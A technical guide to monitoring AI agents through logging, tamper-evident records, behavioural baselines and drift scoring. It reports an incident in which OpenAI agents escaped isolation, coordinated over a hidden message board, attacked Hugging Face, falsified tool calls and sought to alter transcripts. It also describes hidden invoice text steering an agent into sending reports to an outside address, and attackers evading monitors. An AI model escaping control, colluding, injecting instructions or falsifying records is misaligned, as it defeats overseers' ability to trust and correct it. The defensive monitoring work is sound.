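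Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, so that an approval that never happened looks different from one that happened but wasn't logged. They also give every rule three possible results: comply, violate and undecidable. For the invoice agent, a read event without a supplier's name should count as undecidable, because a monitor that counted it as compliant would pass the wrong-supplier run.

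### Actions under a borrowed account

The agent's own log can separately record the agent and the accountant who delegated the task, but the order system may record only the accountant's login. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own. A shared service account is worse, because five agents and an old script may all appear under one name.

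*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper infers that about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability, but some of the remaining 72% of organisations may be able to trace actions in part of their systems.

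One remedy is an access token that names both the user and the agent. JSON Web Tokens, a common format, have an `act` field for the party acting on someone's behalf. The token helps only if the order system logs both names.

An agent may also use the wrong person's login. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents with a shared memory that holds the logins of 99 simulated users, and it separates the person who requested a task from the person whose session token a call carries. If the invoice agent had saved accountant-12's login in its notes and used it on accountant-07's task, the order system would record the action under accountant-12's name, though accountant-12 had nothing to do with the run. The log therefore needs a field for the account used, as well as fields for the agent and its delegator.

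Attribution can also fail between organisations. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent". Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until five days later, when OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

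### What the Hugging Face records showed

During internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' unauthorised shared message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

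The investigators traced messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. One agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent.

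Separate records for each agent would have hidden this pattern. For example, some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. In a single transcript, this could look like a mistake. Individual transcripts did contain evidence of wrongdoing, since agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But a monitor reading one transcript at a time might have raised hundreds of alerts without showing that they belonged to one operation or which agents were coordinating it.

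OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known intrusion steps, and it contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A later search for agents that had used the message board produced a nearly complete set. An operator with many agents should therefore be able to search events by shared resource, such as a folder or a memory store, as well as by agent.

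The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them. It found tool results that happened to contain the current time and spaced the actions evenly between those known times. To test the method, it hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours, in a stretch where known times were sparse. A timestamp on each event would have made this work unnecessary.

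METR's findings have two weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the records, and METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. METR also left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart.

### Protecting the record

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false tool calls, in which the record showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering their transcripts. Those that gave a reason said they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people.

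An agent should therefore have no write access to the log. Some agents in the incident realised that they could edit or delete the log files in their own working environment, but correctly concluded that those files were not the authoritative copy. METR found no agent that had succeeded in changing its main transcript afterwards. The invoice agent's authoritative log should be on a separate system that accepts new events and refuses changes to old ones.

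Nian and colleagues rank protection against later changes in four levels:

- **None:** anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Hash-chained:** each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- **Signed:** a digital signature lets an outsider check the entries without trusting the system that made them.

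Only two of the surveyed approaches had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an operator could send hash-chained records as spans through existing tracing systems, and so may not need a separate channel for them.

A hash chain kept only on the monitored machine is weak, because an intruder who controls the machine could change an early event and recompute every fingerprint after it. Agentmetry, a monitoring tool for coding agents, writes its chain to the monitored machine by default. Regularly copying the latest fingerprint to another system would expose the change. Sharif's draft lets either the host or the agent sign events, but the host is the better choice, because an agent with the signing key could sign a false event.

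Signatures would not have exposed the false tool calls, because the calls were already false when they entered the record. Detecting them requires a second log from an independent source. Hugging Face had one. According to its account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox and correlated them with its own platform logs.

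The invoice agent's operator could compare the gateway's log with the mail server's list of sent messages. If a message from the agent's account has no matching tool call, the gateway's record is incomplete or something else is using the account. The comparison is much weaker if one administrator account can edit both logs, or if the entries in both are copied from the agent's request.

A second log also lets an operator measure coverage. Nian and colleagues define the *action coverage rate* as the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. An operator can't calculate it from the record alone, because the record doesn't contain the missing actions. METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact tool call for 93 and a likely author for another 6. Given the sample size, the true share of messages with a findable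 tool call could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

Operators should measure coverage separately for each tool. In 200 ordinary runs, the invoice agent might make 5,200 list, read and write calls and send 4 messages (illustrative numbers). If the log missed all 4 messages, overall coverage would still be 99.9%. Since 4 messages are too few to sample, the operator should send test messages and check that each one reaches the log.

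## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

Once the log reliably records the agent's actions, an operator can summarise them as a baseline. The operator has to decide whose runs to include, which features of those runs to describe, how long to observe and when to update the baseline.

### Whose behaviour to describe

The narrowest possible unit is one running instance of an agent, but an instance may not run long enough to establish a baseline. In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, Hirschberg (2026) discusses agents on Kubernetes, which runs software in short-lived instances called pods. He says a pod may last from minutes to a few hours, while a monitor needs hours or days to learn what is normal. A monitor that starts afresh with each pod would spend most of its time learning, and an attacker could hide in those periods.

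Hirschberg, whose company ARMO sells such monitoring, recommends attaching the baseline to the deployment, the lasting definition from which Kubernetes creates pods. A new pod can then be compared with weeks of history. But the deployment also stays in place when the agent is updated, so its history can mix behaviour from several versions. An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate baseline for each agent version, but must then build a new one for every release.

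One version of an agent may also do several jobs. Suppose the invoice agent also prepares monthly summaries, and reads 200 invoices and no orders to do so. If the baseline covered both jobs, reading 200 invoices would look normal even when the accountant had asked the agent to check only twelve.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) suggests that these differences between tasks are large. Zavrak trained detectors on ordinary and attacked runs of 80 tasks, using only tool names, a code computed from the arguments and the length of each result. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked run above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.90 when the test tasks had also appeared in training, but only 0.64 when the tasks were new. Zavrak concludes that the detector had memorised which tools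 each task uses. This is a reason to keep a separate baseline for each task type. It also means that testing a monitor on familiar tasks can greatly overstate how well it will work on new ones.

The broadest unit for a baseline is a peer group, such as the invoice agents of five subsidiaries. It provides more data but hides local differences. For example, a bank that only the Polish office uses would also count as normal for the Irish office.

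An operator can use different baseline units for different features. A supplier's address doesn't depend on which model the agent runs on, so one list of known destinations can cover all versions. The order of tool calls may change with the model, so it needs a baseline for each version.

### Which features to include

The table shows a possible baseline for the invoice agent's checking task. All values are illustrative.

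| Feature | Normal behaviour | Departure worth a look |
|---|---|---|
| Tool frequencies | "Send message" in 2% of runs | Messages in 12% of runs |
| Tool order | "Read order" nearly always follows "read invoice" | A report with no orders read |
| Argument ranges | Invoices from €40 to €18,000 | An invoice for €300,000 |
| Data volume | 1 to 3 MB per run | 200 MB in one run |
| Destinations | 35 supplier addresses on file | An address the agent has never used |
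| Length | About two calls per invoice | 400 reads of one order |
| Timing | Runs of 2 to 6 minutes | A run of 40 minutes |

A run's length is better measured in calls per invoice than in total calls. If a supplier sends twice as many invoices in December, calls per run will double while calls per invoice stay the same. AWS's guidance calls such a change in the inputs "data drift" and distinguishes it from a change in how the agent handles the same inputs.

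Hirschberg adds the credentials an agent uses, rather than all those it could use. An agent may have permission for ten accounts but use only two for months. Its first use of a third would then stand out, even though a permission check would allow it.

A baseline of complete tool sequences would be too strict. *TraceAegis* describes a clinic agent that may consult the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order. Its method sorts tools into levels, lets tools on the same level swap places, and then splits each long sequence into short, stable units. For the invoice agent, "list invoices, read invoice, read order" could be one such unit, whichever invoice the agent reads first.

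Features that describe content can be much more informative than names and sizes. When Zavrak gave a detector numerical summaries of the text in arguments and results, AUROC on new tasks rose from 0.64 to 0.92, and a simpler method using the same summaries reached 0.975. All the attacks targeted one model, whereas the ordinary runs came from eight, so part of the gain may come from the detector learning that model's style. The gain may also reflect the kind of attacks used, most of which changed the content of calls but not the choice of tools. Zavrak's detectors learned from labelled attacks, which an operator building a baseline usually doesn't have.

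In one test, a detector that used content still caught just 21 of 57 attacks that changed only the arguments. Swapping one file path for another barely alters a numerical summary of the text. An explicit list or range is therefore a better feature for short values such as bank accounts.

### The learning period

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. Two weeks of data could miss the end of the month, when accountants may ask for extra reports. An agent that runs once a week would produce only four runs in four weeks, so an operator should set a minimum number of runs as well as a minimum period.

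Before computing the baseline, the operator should remove test runs, runs with gaps in the log, confirmed incidents, and runs during outages, when retries inflate the counts. Unusual runs with a legitimate explanation should stay in. If the operator deleted the four runs in which an accountant asked for a message, every later request of that kind would look new.

It also helps to know how much the agent varies when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) says this variation must be measured, by repeating identical prompts, before any attempt to reduce it can be judged. An operator could give the invoice agent the same twelve invoices 20 times in a test environment. If the agent made between 26 and 31 calls per run (illustrative numbers), 29 calls on those invoices next month would not indicate drift.

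### How many runs are enough

Suppose the invoice agent sends no message in *n* runs. If the true rate of messages is *p* per run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a message, the true rate may still be 1%.

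Now suppose an operator has 3,000 runs, spread evenly over 20 task types and 5 versions, and none contains a message.

| Baseline covers | Runs | Messages may still occur in up to |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and versions | 3,000 | 0.1% of runs |
| One version, all tasks | 600 | 0.5% |
| One task type, all versions | 150 | 2% |
| One task type in one version | 30 | 10% |

A narrow baseline describes the current job more closely, but it provides much less evidence about rare actions. After 30 runs without a message, the operator still can't rule out that one legitimate run in ten includes one, so an alert on every first message could produce many false alarms. The broad baseline puts a tighter bound on that rate, but only for the average over all tasks. One task type could involve messages fairly often but have too few runs in the baseline for this to show.

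Real data is usually worse than the table. Rare task types may have only three or four runs. Runs may also not be independent. If 100 runs check nearly identical invoices from one supplier on one day, the operator learns little from them about other suppliers.

A baseline of tool pairs needs far less data than a baseline of longer sequences. Five tools can form 25 ordered pairs but 15,625 sequences of six calls. Thirty runs of 26 calls contain 750 consecutive pairs in total, which is enough for a rough picture of which tool follows which, but far too little data to establish that a particular six-call sequence is abnormal. It is sensible to start with pairs and add longer sequences as runs accumulate.

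### New and short-lived agents

A new agent has no history to build a baseline from, which engineers call the *cold start* problem. The problem is worst for agents that exist for only one job. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports an example from a software company's security chief of AI activity on a virtual machine that lasts 30 seconds. A security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent caused it, and without an identity in the log, the team can't choose the right baseline.

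If a short-lived agent's identity is known, a monitor can compare it with the baseline for its version or role. For instance, if the invoice agent starts a helper to read each large invoice, all the helpers can share one "invoice reader" baseline, even though none lasts more than a minute.

A new version can also borrow from its peers. One simple way is to estimate the rate of an action as

(*k* + *m* × *r*) / (*n* + *m*)

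where *k* is the number of the new version's runs that contain the action, *n* is its total number of runs, *r* is the rate among peers, and *m* sets how many runs the peers' record is worth. Suppose peers send messages in 2% of runs, and the operator sets *m* to 100. After 30 runs without a message, the new version's estimated rate is 2/130, or 1.5%. After 1,000 runs without one, it is 2/1,100, or about 0.2%, and the peers hardly matter any more. (These numbers are illustrative.) The choice of *m* is a judgement about how similar the agents are. If it is too large, the estimate will hide real differences for a long time.

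Test runs can provide the first logs for the baseline before the agent touches live data. Replaying last month's tasks is better than inventing new ones, because invented invoices tend to be tidier than real ones. Test runs still miss cases that first appear in production, such as a supplier who sends scanned handwriting.

In the meantime, the operator can use rules, which don't require a history of runs. For its first 300 runs, the invoice agent might need approval for every message and have access only to known destinations. Some rules should remain afterwards, such as one against sending bank details to unknown addresses, which is useful no matter how many ordinary runs the operator has collected.

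### Bad behaviour in the learning period

Gartner's caution about users who already behave badly when profiling starts also applies to agents. How visible the bad behaviour remains depends on what the baseline stores. Suppose hidden text in a supplier's invoices causes the agent to copy reports to an outside address in 3 of its first 300 runs. A baseline that only lists past destinations will include that address and never raise an alert for it. If the baseline stores frequencies, it will show that the agent used the address in 1% of runs, and an analyst has a chance of noticing it.

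*TraceAegis* makes contamination of the baseline hard to undo. Under a property called monotonicity, new data can add relationships between tools but can never invalidate earlier ones. This keeps rare legitimate sequences in the baseline, but it also keeps every sequence an attacker managed to include. To remove one, an operator would have to rebuild the baseline without the bad runs, which requires a record of the runs used to build it.

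Operators can reduce the risk by comparing the learning runs with their stated objectives. In the example, no accountant had asked for copies to an outside address, so all three runs would fail this comparison. A person should also read the rarest runs and approve the list of destinations before it takes effect. These checks won't catch everything, since the false-report run from the first section passes both comparisons.

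Gradual change during the learning period is harder to see. In the simulations of *Agent Drift* (2026), drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. If real agents changed that quickly, a busy one could drift well before a four-week learning period ended, and the baseline would average its early and late behaviour. But the figure depends on how the simulation models drift, so it doesn't show how quickly deployed agents change. An operator can check for drift by comparing the agent's behaviour in the first and second halves of the learning period.

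### Rolling and fixed baselines

Sources disagree about what should happen after the learning period. AWS recommends a *rolling baseline*, which the operator recomputes from recent runs, and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

A rolling baseline can miss slow drift. Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 runs a week and sends messages in 2% of them, and this share rises by half a percentage point each week (illustrative numbers). Each week has only one more run with a message than the last, which can look like chance. After 20 weeks, the agent sends messages in 12% of runs, but a baseline updated weekly has risen too. A *fixed baseline* from the first week would show a sixfold increase.

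AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* says that when nobody refreshes a baseline, legitimate changes cause false alerts "while gradual drift that redefines the baseline goes undetected". The first claim is right, but later runs can't redefine a baseline that never changes. That kind of drift is a danger when the baseline is refreshed automatically.

#### The Invariant Measurement Layer

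A detailed case for a fixed baseline comes from Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*. He proposes an *Invariant Measurement Layer*, a monitor that compares an agent with a snapshot from the time of its authorisation. The snapshot comes from 50 initial steps. It contains the share of calls to each tool, and the mean and standard deviation of delegation depth, which is how far down a chain of agents an action takes place. Fernandez defines deviation as

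*D* = 0.40 *D*ₜ + 0.35 *D*c + 0.25 *D*ₗ

- *D*ₜ is the distance between the current mix of tools and the snapshot's, from 0 to 1.
- *D*c is the average risk of the tools in use, on a scale from 0 to 1 that somebody must fill in beforehand.
- *D*ₗ is the change in mean delegation depth, divided by twice the snapshot's standard deviation and capped at 1.

The monitor then smooths the result with a running average in which each new value has a weight of 15%.

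*D*c doesn't use the snapshot, so an agent with risky tools always has a raised score, even if it hasn't changed. *D*ₗ would require dividing by zero for an agent that never delegates, such as the invoice agent, because its delegation depth never varies.

Fernandez's main theoretical claim, the Non-Identifiability Theorem, is about *enforcement*, which means checking each action against rules and recording whether it violates one. If one run uses the approved mix of tools and another has drifted far from it, but neither violates a rule, the checks produce the same results for both. No calculation based on those results alone can tell the two runs apart.

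The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that rules are applied to one action at a time, without reference to the snapshot. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement system he knows of fits this assumption, but a weekly limit on messages doesn't, and neither does a rule against sending anything after reading bank details. He accepts that the theorem wouldn't apply to a system that consulted the snapshot. The theorem is a good argument for keeping a baseline alongside single-action rules, but it leaves open whether that baseline should be fixed or rolling.

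The main experiments are simulations in which a program picks from six tools and its habits gradually change after step 50. Fernandez used three scenarios:

| Scenario | Step at which the fixed score passed 0.20 | Final fixed score | Final rolling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tools fall from 75% to 15% of calls | 256 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Delegation depth rises from 1 to 5 | 130 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Safe tools fall to 20%, with more risky calls | 258 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

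Detection therefore took 206, 80 and 208 steps from the start of the drift. The paper's abstract gives an upper figure of 258, which includes the 50 steps before the drift. No violations of the enforcement rules were reported, and none could have been, because the two tools they prohibited were not among the six and their limit on delegation depth was 10.

The rolling detector compared recent tool use with the agent's own history. In the first scenario, its score peaked at 0.39, then fell to 0.27 as drifted behaviour entered that history, an effect Fernandez predicts. Its final score was still higher than the fixed score in two of the three scenarios. The fixed score finished higher only when delegation depth changed, and the rolling detector had no feature for depth. A fair comparison would give both detectors the same features and the same false-alarm rate, but Fernandez reports no false-alarm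 rate for either.

The fixed score also left little room for a threshold between normal and drifted behaviour. In the first scenario, it rose only from 0.15 over 50 steps before the drift to 0.22 over the last 50 steps, although the share of safe tools fell from 72% to 26%.

Fernandez also ran the monitor in n8n, a workflow automation tool, where the score passed 0.30 nine steps into the drift. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, it passed 0.20 after 126 drifting steps on average across six repetitions. The LangGraph test used a mock model, and Fernandez leaves testing agents with live language models to future work. He also acknowledges that an agent trying to keep its score low might evade the monitor.

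The smoothing makes the measure better at detecting slow change than single bad runs. One message to an attacker among the invoice agent's 26 calls would barely change the measure's value.

#### Using both

An operator can keep a rolling baseline for daily monitoring and compare it with a fixed one every month. In the message example, daily monitoring would detect nothing unusual in any single week, but the monthly comparison would show the rate moving away from 2%. Somebody then has to find out why. If accountants have started asking for more messages, the operator can approve a new fixed baseline and record the reason. The operator should also keep the old baseline, because a series of small approvals could otherwise hide the same drift.

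Some features depend on a judge model, a language model that reads a run and rates it. A fixed baseline of its ratings can mislead if the judge changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the judge rates repeatedly. Since those items never change, a shift in their ratings must come from the judge.

Repeating old tasks can also help detect changes in the agent itself. If the invoice agent repeats 20 old tasks in a test environment every week, a change in its actions can't be due to new invoices or requests. The operator would need to reset the agent's memory and the test data each time, and allow for ordinary variation between runs.

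### When to rebuild

A new model, a changed prompt, a new tool and a changed tool description are all reasons to rebuild the baseline. New permissions, new data sources, a new kind of task or a change in the log format can also make the old baseline unsuitable. If a bad run turns up in the learning data, the baseline needs to be rebuilt without it.

A recorded change doesn't justify every departure from the baseline that follows it. Hirschberg suggests three checks: whether the shift coincides with a recorded change, whether the agent's other habits continue, and whether its use of computing resources stays within the usual limits. In one of his examples, a data analysis agent takes on a new access role two hours after a prompt revision. The timing matches, but a new prompt doesn't normally require new access, so the case needs investigation. Hirschberg reports no measurements of how well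 the checks work.

His example suggests rebuilding only the baseline features that a change can explain. After a prompt revision, the invoice agent might read all the invoices before any of the orders, so the operator should relearn the tool order. The list of known destinations should stay the same, because a new prompt for checking invoices gives the agent no reason to write to a new address. If behaviour shifts and nobody can find a recorded change, the operator should investigate before rebuilding, since a rebuild would add the unexplained behaviour to the baseline.

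### What security teams report

The security company Abnormal AI surveyed security professionals for its 2026 State of Behavioral Security Report, and 46% considered their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for agents. IT Brew dates the report to November and says the survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. It also reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, a figure that may come from a different question.

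In a survey reported by Help Net Security, about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective. Roughly half said they maintained baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. The obstacles they named most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity.

IT Brew reports that 87% of the security teams surveyed called their behavioural baselining mostly or comprehensively operational, but this figure covers users and systems in general. A team could give that answer because it profiles employees' sign-ins well, and still have no baseline for a single agent. The survey recorded opinions and did not test anybody's baseline. Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the answers, since it advertises a product in *The Attack Surface That Grew Before Anyone Was Tracking It* that builds behavioural baselines "for every user,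 application, and agent".

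## Scoring a run against the baseline

A monitor can score each new run against the baseline. The simplest scores count things, such as calls or bytes. Others also use the order of the actions, which requires more data. Each kind misses some bad runs that another would catch, so an operator will usually want several.

### Limits on counts and volumes

A count limit compares one number from a run with the range of that number in the baseline. The invoice agent makes about two calls per invoice. If 99% of baseline runs stay below 2.6 calls per invoice (an illustrative figure), the operator can set the limit there, and a run that reads one order 400 times will far exceed it. The operator can set similar limits on data volume, duration and the number of messages.

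The monitor can report the share of baseline runs with a value at least as high as the new run's, rather than a yes or no. This works better than counting standard deviations when a few large but legitimate runs inflate the standard deviation, as often happens with data volume. The monitor should also report the raw value, because a run just above the baseline maximum and a run at a hundred times that maximum both get a share of zero.

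Each extra limit adds false alarms. If ten limits each independently flag 1% of ordinary runs, 9.6% of ordinary runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will exceed at least one limit.

Counts can still be quite informative. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, gave a simple statistical model ten features of each run, including its length, the number of different tools, immediate repeats and the length of the tools' results. They tested it on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic runs unrelated to the simulations in *Agent Drift*. The model reached an AUROC of 0.830, where 0.5 is chance. However, they trained it on labelled attacks, which a baseline doesn't contain. Much of its success came from the length of the tools' results, which seems to reflect how a language model generated the benchmark.

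Counts ignore order. If the invoice agent wrote its report first and read the orders afterwards, every count would look normal.

### Windows of actions never seen before

Forrest and colleagues' profiles of Unix programs suggest a simple way to use the order of actions: list the short sequences that occur in normal runs, then look for new ones in the run being scored. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, found that short sequences separated normal from abnormal behaviour well for several programs. They collected normal behaviour by running a program in as many normal ways as possible and by tracing it in live use.

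With a window of three calls, an ordinary run of the invoice agent that goes "list, invoice, order, invoice, order, report" contains four windows:

- list, invoice, order
- invoice, order, invoice
- order, invoice, order
- invoice, order, report

A short version of the hidden-instruction run is "list, invoice, order, invoice, message". Its last window is "order, invoice, message". If every message in the baseline followed a report, that window is new, and the run's score is one new window out of three. A run that wrote its report before reading anything would start with two new windows.

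A list of windows, like a list of past destinations, doesn't show how common each entry is. Suppose an accountant once asked the agent to query an unreadable invoice immediately, so a message legitimately followed an invoice. The list would then contain "order, invoice, message", and the hidden-instruction run would score zero. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter) compared several ways to model normal behaviour, including plain lists of observed sequences and comparisons of their relative frequencies.

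### Surprise in a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* gives each action a probability that depends only on the action before it. An operator can estimate these probabilities by counting. If the agent read an invoice 1,000 times in the baseline and read an order next on 900 of those occasions, the probability of going from invoice to order is 0.90. The *surprise* of a step, in bits, is

surprise = −log₂ *p*(action | previous action)

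A step with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, and a step with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit. Each further halving of the probability adds a bit. The surprises of a run's steps add up to the surprise of the whole sequence, because the sum of the logarithms of the steps' probabilities is the logarithm of their product.

The probabilities below are illustrative and would suit an agent that usually checks three or four invoices per run. The probabilities from each starting point sum to less than 1 because some steps are not shown.

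| Step | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| List → invoice | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Invoice → order | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Order → invoice | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Order → report | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| Report → end | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Invoice → message | 0.005 | 7.64 |
| Message → end | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The run "list, invoice, order, invoice, order, report, end" has six transitions. Their unrounded surprises add up to 2.88 bits, or 0.48 per transition. The run "list, invoice, order, invoice, message, end" has five transitions and scores 9.38 bits, or 1.88 per transition. The step from invoice to message accounts for 7.64 of those bits, so an analyst can also use the score to find which step to examine.

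A step that never occurred in the baseline has an estimated probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise. The usual remedy is to add a small number α to every count:

*p* = (*c* + α) / (*n* + α*K*)

Here *c* is how often the step occurred, *n* is how often the agent was at its starting point, and *K* is the number of possible next steps, which for the invoice agent is six (five tools and the end of the run). With α = 1, a first message after 700 invoice reads scores 9.46 bits, but after only 30 reads it scores 5.17 bits. The lower score is reasonable, because 30 reads provide little evidence about rare steps. The score also depends on α, and with α = 0.1 it would be 12.77 bits after 700 reads. An alert should therefore label a new step as new as well as give its score.

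Each probability in the chain depends only on the previous action. If the agent checked only one of twelve invoices and then wrote its report, every step would be ordinary and the run would average 0.55 bits. An operator can make each probability depend on the last two actions, but would then have to estimate about five times as many probabilities.

*Hidden Markov models* instead assume that a run passes through stages the log doesn't show, such as reading files and then sending data out, and estimate the stage from the actions. *ChainWatch* (2026) cites earlier research in which such models predicted the next stage of a network attack from a sequence of alerts. The principle is that events which look harmless one at a time can reveal an attack in sequence, and *ChainWatch* applies it to tool calls. It also notes that the published evaluations of three defences for tool calls include no multi-step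 attacks.

### Single bad steps in long runs

The total surprise of a run grows with its length, so long harmless runs can score higher than short bad ones. The table applies the same illustrative probabilities to five runs.

| Run | Transitions | Total (bits) | Average | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two invoices checked, then a report | 6 | 2.88 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| A message straight after an invoice | 5 | 9.38 | 1.88 | 7.64 |
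| Twelve invoices checked, then a report | 26 | 9.55 | 0.37 | 1.84 |
| The invoice-to-message step among 40 ordinary transitions | 41 | 26.85 | 0.65 | 7.64 |
| The same invoice and order read 200 times, then a report | 402 | 134.86 | 0.34 | 1.84 |

Friday's ordinary run of twelve invoices has a slightly worse total score than the run with the suspicious message. Dividing the total by the number of transitions corrects this but causes *dilution*, where ordinary steps mask a suspicious one. Adding the same suspicious step to 40 ordinary transitions that average 0.48 bits raises the average only to 0.65, not far above the 0.55 of a harmless run with one invoice. Averaging numerical summaries of a run's text can hide a bad step in the same way.

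The monitor should therefore also record the highest single-step score, which is 7.64 bits however long the run is. A *moving window*, the average score over a few consecutive transitions, helps detect clusters of moderately unusual steps. Three consecutive steps with a probability of 0.05 score only 4.32 bits each, well below the suspicious message. But a five-transition window containing those three steps and two ordinary ones averages 2.79 bits, compared with 1.91 for a window containing the message and four ordinary transitions.

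Scoring a run by its highest-scoring step has its own bias against long runs, because they have more chances to contain a rare but legitimate step. If a message follows one in 200 invoice reads in ordinary runs, about 6% of ordinary runs with 12 reads will contain such a step, compared with about 39% of those with 100 reads. Long runs may need a separate limit.

The loop in the last row has the most normal average score of any run, because the agent alternates between invoice and order as it does in normal runs. Only its total score and length stand out. A limit on calls per invoice would catch the loop immediately, so it is worth keeping simple counts after adding a model of action sequences.

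### How much order adds

The AgentDrift tests give a rough estimate of how much the order of tool calls contributes. When Abbasi and colleagues added counts of each tool to the ten features, AUROC rose from 0.830 to 0.879. A small neural network that took the tool names in order and the same ten features reached 0.936. The tool counts account for nearly half of the total gain, and using the names in order with a more flexible model accounts for the rest.

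The neural network lost its advantage when many tools were new. To simulate new tools, the researchers hid a growing share of the tool names at test time. With every name hidden, the network's AUROC fell to 0.674, while the model with only the ten features stayed at 0.830. The network fell behind the model based on tool counts once somewhere between a quarter and half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. This happened because training had never adjusted the input that the network received for an unknown tool. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely solved the problem, and the network then scored 0.943 with all names visible and 0.794 with none.

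A Markov chain has a simpler version of the same problem, because the baseline contains no steps into or out of a new tool. If the invoice agent gets a tool for converting currencies, the monitor should report "new tool" once, rather than report high surprise in every run that uses it until the operator rebuilds the baseline.

Detectors trained on one set of runs may also fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. None did better than chance on AgentDojo, where their AUROC ranged from 0.473 to 0.520. One was a reconstruction of DriftNet, a detector published in September 2026 that takes a numerical summary of every step as input. Its AUROC was 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo.

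The near-perfect score is less impressive because a model that only weighted words and word pairs scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. It could do so because each category of run had its own template. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs but in under 5% of attacked ones. An operator should therefore rely little on a vendor's benchmark score and test a detector on runs of the agent it will monitor.

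An attacker who knows the baseline may be able to stay within it. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Adding arguments to the score

None of the scores so far depend on arguments, so the wrong-supplier run, with its three invoices from supplier B, has the same Markov score as an ordinary run.

Adding supplier names to the actions, so that "read invoice from A" and "read invoice from B" count as different steps, is of limited help. Both suppliers are familiar, and with dozens of suppliers most of the possible steps would be too rare to estimate. The operator could instead record whether each invoice comes from the same supplier as the one before, which needs much less data. If the supplier changes for only 1% of invoices in the baseline, each switch adds 6.64 bits. This would expose a run that mixes suppliers,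 provided that accountants rarely ask for two suppliers at once. If all twelve invoices came from supplier B, the run would still look normal, and only a comparison with the stated objective would reveal the mistake.

Another approach is to model where each tool-call argument came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph whose nodes are the user's request and every tool call. If a later call uses a value from an earlier one as an argument, an edge connects the earlier call to the later one. The system treats any value whose source it cannot find as hostile. It also calculates each argument's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of consecutive untrusted sources leading to it.

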